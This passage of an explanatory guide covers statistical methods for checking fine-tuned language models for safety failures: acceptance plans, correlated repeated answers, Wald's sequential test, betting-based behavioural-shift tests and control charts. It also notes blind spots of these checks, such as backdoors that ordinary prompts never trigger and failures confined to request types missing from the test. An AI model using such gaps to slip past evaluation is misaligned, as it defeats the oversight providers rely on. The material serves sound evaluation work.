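| True failure rate | 86 prompts, 2 failures allowed | 100 prompts, 6 allowed | 560 prompts, 19 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 75.3% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 3% | 52.1% | 96.9% | 75.5% |
| 4% | 32.7% | 89.4% | 27.3% |
| 5% | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% |
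| 7% | 5.5% | 44.4% | under 0.1% |

The limit of 19 failures in 560 prompts is 3.4%, well below the 5% failure rate the provider wants to stop. The gap allows for chance, because a model that truly fails 5% of the time will often fail fewer than the expected 28 prompts. Quality engineers call the range between 2% and 5% the indifference zone. Three-quarters of models with a true failure rate of 3% would pass this test. If the provider finds that unacceptable, it should lower the 5% figure and use more prompts.

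All of this assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. The imperfect judge in the earlier example would report failure rates of 4.9% and 7.4% for models whose true rates are 2% and 5%. The gap between the reported rates is smaller relative to the noise, so the test needs about 1,400 prompts to keep its own error rates the same. That figure also assumes the provider knows the judge's error rates exactly. Improving the judge could well be cheaper than running more than twice as many prompts.

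### Smaller tests and zero-failure rules

With 100 prompts, no choice of *c* meets both targets. To keep false alarms under 1%, the provider has to allow 6 failures, which lets through about 77% of the models it wants to stop. To keep misses under 5%, it can allow only 1 failure, which holds back about 60% of acceptable models.

A short test can still catch severe damage. The plan that allows 6 failures in 100 prompts stops 95% of models that fail on 11.5% of prompts. A test this short suits the small prompt sets written for one customer, as long as the provider doesn't treat a pass as evidence that the failure rate is below 5%. A provider can also use fewer prompts by stopping once the result is clear (see "Stopping a test early without raising the error rate").

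A rule that allows no failures needs only 59 prompts to keep the miss rate below 5%, but it holds back about 70% of acceptable models. Even with one prompt, it exceeds the 1% false alarm limit, because an acceptable model fails a single prompt 2% of the time. If the provider kept its 560 prompts and allowed no failures, about one acceptable model in 80,000 would pass.

A test with no failures still puts a limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three, if none of *n* independent prompts produces a failure, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact bound for 520 clean results as 0.57%. But a model that fails once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is weak evidence against harms that rare.

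A test with one failure isn't always evidence against the model either. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%. After 520 prompts without a failure, the odds shift towards 0.5% by a factor of about 14. With one failure, they still shift towards 0.5%, by a factor of about 7, because both rates would normally produce more than one failure in 520 prompts. Blocking the model because of that one failure would therefore go against the provider's own evidence.

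### Twenty answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer on one try and a bad one on the next. A provider with only 200 prompts might therefore send each one 20 times and count 4,000 answers. The binomial formula would be wrong for those answers because they aren't independent, since a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once is likely to do it again.

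The intraclass correlation *ρ* measures this. It is 0 if a second answer to the same prompt is as informative as an answer to a new prompt, and 1 if every answer to a prompt gets the same verdict. With *m* answers per prompt, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 4,000 answers carry about as much information as 381 independent ones. Sending the same 200 prompts more times cannot raise that number above 200/*ρ*, or 400.

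The acceptance plan would not work as intended if the provider ignored the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Suppose the provider sent 28 prompts 20 times each, which also makes 560 answers, and kept the limit of 19 failures. If the prompts' failure rates follow a beta distribution, the usual assumption for clustered data, and the correlation is 0.5, the provider would hold about 20% of its acceptable models instead of 1%. A single prompt that the model always fails would produce 20 failures and put the model over the limit. The provider would also pass many more unacceptable models, because the 28 prompts would sometimes miss the kinds of requests those models fail on.

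A correlation of 0.5 is not extreme. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times under each of two instructions, and measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model's five attempts all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots mention individual people, measured a lower correlation of 0.258, but it collected about 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones.

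These studies aren't about safety, and the correlation may be different for refusals, though there is some indirect evidence that it is also high. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts. A provider can roughly estimate its own correlation by sending some prompts two or three times, which Zhou and colleagues found to be enough.

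If new prompts cost nothing, the best use of a fixed number of answers is one per prompt, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that asking each question three times on MMLU, a general knowledge test, gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on more questions. But good prompts take work to write and check. In Zhou and colleagues' data, repeating problems became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 model answers.

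Repeating a prompt is also useful when it asks for something very dangerous, because the provider may want to know whether the model ever complies, and one refusal doesn't settle that. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that testing with few answers per prompt substantially underestimated the risk of failure in operation. The provider could send each dangerous prompt 20 times, count it as failed if any answer is bad, and treat each prompt, rather than each answer, as one item in the acceptance plan. The plan's limits would then have to apply to the share of prompts that fail, since a model that gives a bad answer 2% of the time will fail more than 2% of prompts.

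Published results sometimes don't make clear whether the item being counted is a prompt or an answer. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, whose documentation reported bad results on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, and in one of the four cases only about half the samples went wrong. The reported figure therefore doesn't give the share of answers that were bad, which is what users would experience.

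Different prompts can also be correlated. If a provider writes 25 variations of each scenario and the correlation within a scenario is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 560 prompts give about as much information as 165 independent ones. The plan's error rates hold only if the prompts are independent, so 560 scenarios with one prompt each are much better than 22 scenarios with 25 each.

### Separate limits for separate harms

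Suppose the 560 prompts cover ten kinds of harm, with 56 prompts each. A model that fails 20% of the prompts in one category and 1% in the others fails 2.9% overall, or about 16 prompts on average. It stays within the limit of 19 about four times in five. About 11 of the 16 failures come from one category, but the low failure rates in the other nine bring down the overall rate, as the general questions did for the model trained on animal breeding data.

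The provider can detect failures concentrated in one category from the answers it already has. It can keep the overall limit and also hold any model with more than 4 bad answers in one category. That rule wrongly holds only 0.5% of models that fail 2% of a category's prompts, and it catches 99% of those that fail 20%. Each category still has too few prompts to separate a 2% failure rate from a 5% one, so the rule reliably stops only models that fail about 16% or more. Running the full plan in each category would take 5,600 prompts per model. Each extra limit also adds false alarms (see "Investigating held jobs and counting false alarms").

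A good score on one harm shouldn't compensate for a bad score on another. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) analyses release rules that let a model pass if it passes enough of its tests, for example four out of five. Such a rule makes sense when all five tests are imperfect measures of the same thing. When each requirement is mandatory, each needs its own check, and the model must pass them all. OpenAI follows this pattern by setting a separate threshold for each of its 13 categories.

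Thresholds should also depend on how bad the harm is. The illustrative provider might tolerate a 2% failure rate for rude answers, but for sexual content involving minors it accepts only 0.1% and wants to stop models that fail at 1%. With the same error rates as before, the smallest plan has 773 prompts and allows 3 failures. Allowing no failures would take only 299 prompts but would hold about 26% of the models that fail at 0.1%. For a harm this serious, the provider may prefer the stricter rule and investigate the extra models it holds.

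Kaur derives the strictness from the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model costs *L* times as much as delaying a safe one. Deployment is then worthwhile only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to *L*. If *L* is 100 and the odds start out even, the test has to shift them by a factor of 100. When the choice is between a dangerous failure rate and half that rate, a clean result needs the following number of prompts:

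| Dangerous failure rate | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The most serious harms combine a high *L* with a low tolerable rate, so they need the longest tests, and for some of them no practical number of ordinary prompts will be enough. Kaur suggests looking instead for a more discriminating test, such as a skilled attacker who nearly always succeeds against unsafe models and rarely succeeds against safe ones. One attempt by such an attacker can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts. To find out how discriminating the attacker is, the provider has to try the same attack on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

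### The prompts a pass applies to

The binomial formula assumes prompts are drawn at random from a larger collection, but a provider usually sends every model the same prompts. If a model always answered each prompt the same way, its score on that fixed set would have no sampling error, because a second run would give the same count. The 1% and 5% error rates would then apply across the different sets of prompts the provider could have drawn.

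NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of its guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty in the two can be very different. In Zhou and colleagues' data, treating all repeated answers as independent made the margin of error about twice as wide as it should be for the 99 problems in the test, and about half as wide for new problems.

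A provider cares about the wider population of prompts, but must define it. One practical solution is to write a bank of, say, 10,000 safety prompts and draw 560 at random for each test. The error rates then apply to the whole bank. The parent model can answer the same 560, so the provider can still compare the two models prompt by prompt, although the failure count will also vary a little between draws.

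The formula's result applies only to the bank of test prompts. In an extreme case Kaur describes, a model misbehaves only on a type of request that is nearly absent from the test but makes up most of its real traffic. That model can pass a test of any length and still fail most of the time in use. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The similarity score was about 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and less than 0.06 between the benchmarks and the real messages. The benchmarks were designed to resemble attacks, so this difference doesn't make them bad, and nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But a 2% failure rate on such a set doesn't predict how often ordinary users will see a bad answer.

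*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) looked for benchmark prompts that test each safety behaviour developers promise in their documentation, and found that a benchmark with the right category name may not test the documented behaviour. The study also modified prompts that the models had refused and looked for cases where they now complied. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these apparent failures, or 6.1%. In the rest, the modification had changed what the prompt was asking for, or the model had not really complied. A provider that automatically generates new prompts to fill out its bank would need the same human check, or its counts of bad answers would be far too high.

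### A capability index for AI products

Acceptance plans give a yes or no. Factories also use a capability index, usually written *C*pk, to express how comfortably a process stays within its specification. It is the distance from the process average to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations of the items. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, adapted the idea to AI products in four steps:

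1. The developer and the people who will rely on the system agree on a specification limit, such as a minimum success rate.
2. The developer draws a stratified test sample, which contains each kind of case in its real proportion.
3. A computer draws 1,000 new samples from the test results, with replacement, and recalculates the success rate each time. This technique, called bootstrapping, gives a 95% confidence interval.
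4. The developer divides the distance between the average and the specification limit by the distance between the average and the end of the interval on the same side.

An index below 1 is unacceptable and an index above 2 is excellent. Albertini and colleagues tried the index on a system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms from photographs. The system had to be right for at least 70% of images and was right for 35 of 42, or 83%. The confidence interval was 71.4% to 92.9%, which gives an index of 1.12. This meant that the company could consider deploying the system but should monitor it. A system for detecting credit card fraud, which had to catch 98% of frauds and caught 99.1%, had an index of 1.98.

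The name is misleading because the new index measures something different from the old one. A confidence interval shrinks as an inspector measures more of a factory's items, but the standard deviation of the items doesn't. With four times as many photographs and the same success rate, the deck system's index would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2, from barely adequate to excellent, without any improvement in the system. The effect is even larger for the fraud system, whose index would be between 5 and 6 if the interval were based on all 9,033 frauds in the published results. The reported interval therefore probably came from a smaller sample.

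For the illustrative provider, with 560 prompts and an upper limit of 5%, the index is about 1.0 for a model with 19 bad answers and 0.9 for one with 20, so it would lead to almost the same decisions as the acceptance plan. With 100 prompts, requiring an index of at least 1 would allow only 2 bad answers, and the provider would hold about a third of its acceptable models. The four steps set no false alarm rate, so the provider would not learn this from them beforehand. The bootstrap also fails for the best models. If a model gives no bad answers, the new samples can't contain any either, so the interval has no width and calculating the index requires dividing by zero.

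The traditional index also has a problem with small samples. Many industrial rules decide whether to accept a batch from the average and standard deviation of a few measurements, and engineers usually calculate the risks by assuming the measurements follow a bell curve. Osan (2026), in *Phasing out Monte Carlo*, calculated the exact risks for measurements that don't, and found that the usual acceptance probabilities can be off by around 10 percentage points in either direction. Counting bad answers doesn't require assuming a bell curve.

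Albertini and colleagues interviewed four AI practitioners about the method, including the two who had supplied the systems. All four liked it and said they would use it, but they had doubts about every step except bootstrapping. Their worries about bootstrapping were practical, since some colleagues would have to learn it and the extra computation might need a separate process. One practitioner doubted that anyone could set a limit for very abstract problems, and pointed out that stratified sampling can't repair an unrepresentative dataset. The same person asked what the index adds when a system is obviously good or bad. Another thought the index was valid only if a single measurement captures everything that matters to the business.

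The practitioner behind the deck system raised the objection that matters most for safety, which is that sampling in real proportions is sometimes undesirable. Fraud is rare, so a proportional sample contains very little of it. Requests for help with a serious crime are also rare in chatbot traffic, and a proportional sample of 560 prompts might contain none. A provider can borrow the idea of deliberately covering each kind of case, but it should set the number of prompts for each harm by how serious the harm is and how low a failure rate it needs to detect.

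## Stopping a test early without raising the error rate

The fixed plan sends 560 prompts to every model, even one that has already failed 30 of the first 100. The plan allows 19 bad answers, so a model fails the test at its 20th, regardless of how it answers the remaining prompts. Stopping the test there leaves both error rates unchanged. A model that gives bad answers 5% of the time reaches its 20th after about 400 prompts on average.

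Stopping only once the outcome is certain saves almost no prompts on acceptable models, because the provider can't be certain that one will pass until about 550 prompts are done. Most customers mean well, so most of the prompts probably go to models that will pass. To save those prompts, the provider has to stop while the outcome is still uncertain, and careless rules for doing so raise the error rate.

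### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Suppose the illustrative provider checks the count of bad answers after every prompt. It holds the model as soon as the count is so high that an acceptable model, with a 2% failure rate, would have at most a 1% chance of doing so badly by that point. Two bad answers in the first 7 prompts are enough, or three in the first 22. Each check has a false alarm rate of 1% or less, but the provider makes hundreds of checks and acts on the first unlucky streak instead of waiting for later answers to dilute it. Over 560 prompts, this rule would hold between 5% and 6% of models that fail at exactly 2%. If all 10,000 monthly jobs were like that, the provider would have more than 500 false alarms instead of about 100.

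A longer test makes this worse. The probability that the provider compares with 1% is a p-value, and Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who watches a p-value continuously will eventually reject, even if nothing is wrong. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) show that if each look has at least a chance *c* of a false alarm, regardless of earlier results, then *T* looks produce at least one with probability at least 1 − e^(−*cT*). With *c* at 1%, that is at least 39% after 50 looks. The risk grows more slowly in the provider's case because successive looks share most of their data.

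Rerunning a failed test until the model passes is the same mistake in the other direction, and it raises the miss rate.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s, and *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that he was working on quality control at the time. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running score called the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of the answers so far if the true failure rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 2%.

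The ratio starts at 1. A bad answer multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, and a good answer multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. After *n* prompts with *d* bad answers it is

Λ = 2.5^*d* × 0.969^(*n* − *d*).

The provider holds the model if Λ rises to an upper boundary *A*, passes it if Λ falls to a lower boundary *B*, and otherwise sends another prompt.

The boundaries follow from the error rates. Every sequence of answers that ends at the upper boundary is at least *A* times as probable for a 5% model as for a 2% model. The chance of holding a 5% model must therefore be at least *A* times the chance of holding a 2% model. If *α* is the false alarm rate and *β* the miss rate, then 1 − *β* ≥ *Aα*. The same argument at the lower boundary gives *β* ≤ *B*(1 − *α*). Wald treated both as equalities:

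*A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* = 0.95/0.01 = 95

*B* = *β*/(1 − *α*) = 0.05/0.99 = 0.0505.

In practice nobody needs to calculate Λ during the test, because each boundary corresponds to a count of bad answers:

| Prompts so far | Pass with at most | Hold with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | cannot pass yet | 7 |
| 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 200 | 3 | 12 |
| 300 | 6 | 15 |
| 400 | 9 | 18 |
| 560 | 15 | 24 |

A model that gives no bad answers passes after 97 prompts, and each bad answer delays passing by about 30 prompts. A model can be held after as few as five prompts, if it answers all five badly.

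The average length of the test follows from the logarithm of Λ, which changes by addition. For a 2% model, the average change per prompt is

0.02 × ln 2.5 + 0.98 × ln(0.95/0.98) = −0.0121.

For models that fail on 2% of prompts, the test ends near ln *B* = −2.99 in 99% of cases and near ln *A* = 4.55 in the other 1%, so the average end point is −2.91. Dividing this by the average change per prompt, −0.0121, gives about 240 prompts. The same calculation gives about 257 prompts for a model that fails on 5%. If all 10,000 models failed on 2% of prompts, the provider would need 2.4 million answers a month instead of 5.6 million.

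These averages don't account for overshoot. A bad answer multiplies the ratio by 2.5, so the last one usually carries it well past 95. The test therefore takes somewhat longer for unacceptable models than the formula predicts, and raises somewhat fewer false alarms. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) stress in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than *α* + *β*, not that each rate stays within its own limit. For this provider the worst case is harmless, at 1.05% false alarms or 5.05% misses. Boundaries of 1/*α* = 100 and *β* = 0.05 guarantee both rates and add only a few prompts to the average.

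### Models between the two rates

Wald's test is hard to beat at the two rates it was built for. As Fischer and Ramdas recount, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer prompts on average at either of them. The proof doesn't cover models between the two rates, and these take longest:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing, Wald's test | Chance of passing, fixed plan | Average prompts, Wald's test |
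|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 138 |
| 2% | 99% | 99.0% | 240 |
| 3% | 76% | 75.5% | 448 |
| 4% | 24% | 27.3% | 408 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.4% | 257 |

The two tests make nearly the same decisions. Testing is slowest when the model's failure rate is about 3.3%, because good and bad answers then cancel out on average and the ratio doesn't tend toward either boundary. Such a model needs about 477 prompts on average, still fewer than 560, but roughly a third of these tests would be undecided after 560 prompts and a few would run far longer.

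The provider should therefore set a maximum, say 1,000 prompts, and decide in advance what happens to a model that reaches it. Holding those models adds some false alarms, while passing them adds some misses. A person could reasonably review them instead, since a model that reaches the limit is probably neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

When a test can stop early, the provider also has to shuffle the prompts. If the easy ones came first, a bad model could pass before it reached the hard ones. A short test has few prompts for each kind of harm. With ten kinds, a model that passes after 97 prompts has answered only about ten on each. The provider can let the overall verdict stand and keep sending prompts until every category has enough for its own limit, though this reduces the number of prompts saved.

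### Testing by betting

Wald's test needs two failure rates chosen beforehand. A newer family of tests drops that requirement and remains valid no matter when or why the provider stops. These tests are usually explained as a gambling game in which a bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each prompt that the model is worse than it should be. If the model is acceptable, the odds are fair, so the bettor's wealth can't grow on average.

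Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. If that happens with probability *P*, the average final wealth is at least 100 × *P*. Since the average can't exceed 1, *P* is at most 1%. The general form of this result is Ville's inequality: a provider that holds a model only when the wealth reaches 1/*α* has a false alarm rate of at most *α*, however often it checks and however long the test runs.

The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is a wealth of this kind. For a 2% model, the average multiplier is

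0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × (0.95/0.98) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1,

which makes it a fair bet. For any lower failure rate the bet loses money on average, so the guarantee covers every acceptable model.

The bettor can also change the stake along the way, as long as each bet is placed before the answer arrives. In the invented comparison with the parent, 20 of the 25 disagreements went against the new model. Each would have been a coin toss if fine-tuning made no difference. A bettor who stakes half the current wealth each time on the new model being worse ends with 1.5^20 × 0.5^5 = 104, just enough to hold the job at a 1% false alarm rate. McNemar's test on the same 25 disagreements gave a probability of 0.2%, which is considerably stronger evidence. The betting test gives weaker evidence because it allows stopping at any moment. Its result also depends on the stake. A bettor who staked 40% would have finished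 with only 65, too little to hold the job.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues use the same freedom to let an auditor choose each new prompt after seeing the earlier answers, and they sometimes reach a conclusion with only 20 prompts. A successful bet shows that the model has a weak spot, but a bet may fail only because the auditor chose prompts that missed it.

### The behavioural-shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, brought betting to the comparison of a model with its earlier version. Their test needs no access to the models' weights. It needs a scoring function that grades each answer from 0 to 1, for example by how toxic it is, and a tolerance *ε* for changes too small to matter. It then repeats four steps:

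1. Send the next prompt to both models and score the answers. Call the original model's score *b* and the new model's score *b′*.
2. Use a small neural network *φ*, trained only on earlier scores, to turn each score into a number between −½ and ½. Multiply the wealth by [1 + *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b′*)] / e^*ε*.
3. If the wealth has reached 1/*α*, stop and report a change.
4. Otherwise, retrain the network on all the scores so far, so that it would have made the wealth grow as fast as possible, and go on to the next prompt.

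The network learns how the two sets of scores differ, and the test bets on that difference. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap, *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b′*), that any network of this type could find. If the distance is at most *ε*, the numerator averages at most 1 + *ε*, which never exceeds e^*ε*. The wealth then can't grow on average, so Ville's inequality applies.

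This test compares whole distributions of scores, so it can detect that a model has become extremely toxic on a few prompts even if its average score hasn't changed. It also detects improvements, and a provider would not want to hold a job because of those.

For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues damaged three open-weight chat models that are now well out of date (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B) by fine-tuning each on 50,000 unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints. They compared the checkpoints with the originals on prompts known to provoke toxic text, scoring the answers with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater. They ran the test 48 times for each checkpoint, with a 5% false alarm rate, no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts. It detected almost 80% of changes even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original. The test needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred,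 to detect changes in more heavily damaged checkpoints.

The experiment measured false alarms by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the answers. The early-stopping test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models after 4,000 prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a conventional test for differences between distributions, raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the models when it was repeated after every batch of 25 prompts. That is two of 24 runs for each model, so the mathematical argument against repeating a conventional test is much stronger evidence than this experiment.

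### Setting the tolerance

A test with no tolerance would hold nearly every job, because even benign fine-tuning changes a model's behavior. In their second set of experiments, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and turning code into text, and all five versions became more toxic. One was more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

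They then varied the tolerance. The lowest value, 0.0038, was the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, which control how random its word choices are. At low tolerances, the test detected all five versions in every run. As the tolerance rose towards a version's estimated distance from the original, the test detected that version less often and eventually not at all. The distance estimates are unreliable, since some kept growing as the network was given more data.

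For a provider, the natural tolerance is the drift that harmless fine-tunes cause. When answers are graded good or bad, the distance is just under the change in failure rate, so the invented floor of 1.35 percentage points becomes an *ε* of 0.0135. The test can still miss larger changes. Suppose a new model does worse than its parent on 4% of prompts and better on 1%, which makes it 3 points worse overall, more than twice the tolerance. The best possible bet adds an average of about 0.0096 per prompt to the logarithm of the wealth, but dividing by e^*ε* subtracts 0.0135. The wealth therefore tends to shrink, and the test would usually miss this model however many prompts it used.

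Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance, but they assume that the network can bet well enough to more than offset the division. No network can do so in this example. Their guarantee against false alarms still holds.

Including the tolerance *ε* in the bet fixes this. After each prompt, the test multiplies the wealth by 1 + *λ*(*D* − *ε*), where *λ* is the stake and *D* is 1 if only the new model fails the prompt, −1 if only the parent fails, and 0 otherwise. With a small enough stake, the wealth grows in the long run for any rise in the failure rate beyond the tolerance, but not for improvements. In the example, it would reach 100 after roughly 1,500 prompts with the best stake, compared with about 480 without a tolerance, because a 3-point rise is harder to distinguish from the allowed 1.35 points than from zero.

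Either version of the test would miss some changes. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to detect backdoors and other isolated changes that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

### Later tests

More recent work focuses on human labels, which cost far more than model answers. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) has people label only the prompts on which the two models disagree, which are also the prompts McNemar's test uses. If the models disagree less often than the tolerance, the update is safe and needs no labels. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every prompt.

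The language models in that study were small and did a classification task, in which identical answers are common. Two chatbots almost never word an answer identically, and Balachandran makes no claim about open-ended answers graded by a judge. Balachandran's warning that the decision to label an answer must not depend on how the answer turned out still applies, however. If a provider adds cases to the test because users complained about them, the guarantee no longer holds.

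Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, build the tolerance into the bet, as in the repair above, and run four such bets at once. The verdict is that the new model is better than the old one, worse, or within tolerance of it. An AI judge predicts every result, and people label only selected prompts to correct it. On a large set of exam questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, Balachandran's method needed on average 6.65 times as many labels as theirs, and random labelling without the judge needed 5.41 times as many. None of the methods reached a wrong verdict in 9,600 runs.

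Zhou, Xie and Liu measured accuracy, and nobody has yet shown the same savings for safety. Under their method, a test can run much slower if people check only the answers that the judge rates with low confidence. A single high-confidence mistake by the judge could overturn the estimate, so the bettor has to keep every stake small in case one occurs. Providers should therefore also have people check some answers that the judge rates as clearly fine.

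Simulations of repeated updates also support measuring the tolerance from the provider's original model. *TAME* (2026) found that comparing each version with the previous one protected against accumulated losses only if the tolerance was zero, while comparing each version with the original model gave the same protection with a small tolerance.

### Which test to use

| | Fixed plan | Wald's test | Behavioural-shift test |
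|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the failure rate acceptable? | Is the failure rate acceptable? | Has behaviour changed by more than *ε*? |
| Prompts | 560 | About 240 at a 2% failure rate, 257 at 5%, up to 477 between | Often hundreds for a clear change; no natural end if nothing has changed |
| False alarms | About 1% | At most 1%, with boundaries of 100 and 0.05 | At most *α*, whenever the provider stops |
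| Misses | 4.4% at a 5% failure rate | At most 5%, with the same boundaries | No fixed rate |
| Main assumptions | Independent prompts, number fixed in advance | Independent prompts in random order, two rates fixed in advance | A reliable scoring function and a well-chosen tolerance |

The illustrative provider should use Wald's test for its main decision. It needs a verdict that most of its models are acceptable, and the behavioural-shift test can't give one, because a bettor who hasn't won yet may just need more prompts. The one-sided version of the betting test, with the tolerance inside the bet, suits the comparison with the parent. Both tests can use the same answers from the new model, and if the prompts come from a fixed bank, the provider need only collect and grade the parent's answers once.

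## Tracking results across jobs, customers and time

The tests described so far judge each model on its own. A customer's last seven models could each correctly pass with slightly more bad answers than the customer's earlier models, and the provider would miss the change. A control chart tracks the scores in order and signals when they have probably shifted, even if every score passes.

### Three kinds of chart

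All three common charts need the average *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the scores when nothing is wrong. The simplest is Shewhart's. It plots each score *x* and signals when one falls outside

*μ* ± 3*σ*.

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest point, so ten slightly high scores in a row count for no more than one. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. It first expresses each score in standard deviations from the average, *y* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

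*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*).

The chart signals when *C* exceeds a limit *h*. Scores more than *k* above average raise the sum, and all others lower it, but never below zero. A second sum can detect falls in the same way. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that *k* should be half the shift the engineer wants to catch, which follows from the CUSUM's connection to Wald's sequential test. Both methods add up evidence for a bad state against a good one. Wald's test stops when the evidence favours the good state, whereas a CUSUM returns to zero and continues because the process may still change later.

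The exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA, plots a blend of the new score and the previous blend:

*z*ᵢ = *λx*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*z*ᵢ₋₁, starting from *z*₀ = *μ*.

With *λ* at 0.2, the newest score gets a fifth of the weight, the one before it 16%, and so on down. After *i* points the limits are

*μ* ± *Lσ* √( *λ*/(2 − *λ*) × [1 − (1 − *λ*)^(2*i*)] ).

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for all three, assuming independent scores that follow a bell curve. Here the CUSUM has *k* = ½ and *h* = 5, the EWMA has *λ* = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938, and each chart watches for both rises and falls:

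| Shift in the average | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false signals) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5*σ* | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1*σ* | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2*σ* | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3*σ* | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The Shewhart column is easy to check. With no shift, a score falls more than three standard deviations from its average 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 points. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the upper limit is only two standard deviations above the new average, so 2.3% of scores exceed it, or one in 44. The CUSUM detects the same shift four times as fast and still gives fewer false signals.

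A Shewhart chart detects a sudden large change slightly faster than a CUSUM, so engineers often run both. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) at the US Food and Drug Administration similarly found that three-sigma limits worked well for spotting single medical images of the wrong kind, and the CUSUM for detecting small lasting changes. In a simulated stream of 100 chest X-rays a day, they detected a rise in wrong images from 0–1% to 3–5% within two days.

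### Ten jobs that all pass

Suppose a customer of the illustrative provider fine-tunes the same parent model every week on new data for the same task. The provider sends 560 prompts to each model and allows 19 bad answers. The customer's earlier models averaged 10 bad answers, with a standard deviation of 3 (all invented figures). A Shewhart chart's upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or 10 + 3 × 3 = 19. This is the same as the pass mark, so the chart's upper limit would catch no model that the pass mark misses.

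For the CUSUM, it is easier to work in bad answers than in standard deviations. With *k* at ½, the provider subtracts 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 from each count, and with *h* at 5, the limit is 15. The next ten jobs go as follows:

| Job | Bad answers | Minus 11.5 | CUSUM (limit 15) | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 | 10.6 |
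| 5 | 12 | +0.5 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| 6 | 15 | +3.5 | 6.5 | 11.7 |
| 7 | 13 | +1.5 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 16 | +4.5 | 12.5 | 12.8 |
| 9 | 11 | −0.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 17 | +5.5 | 17.5 | 13.3 |

All ten models pass, but the CUSUM signals at job 10. So does the EWMA, whose limit by then is 12.9.

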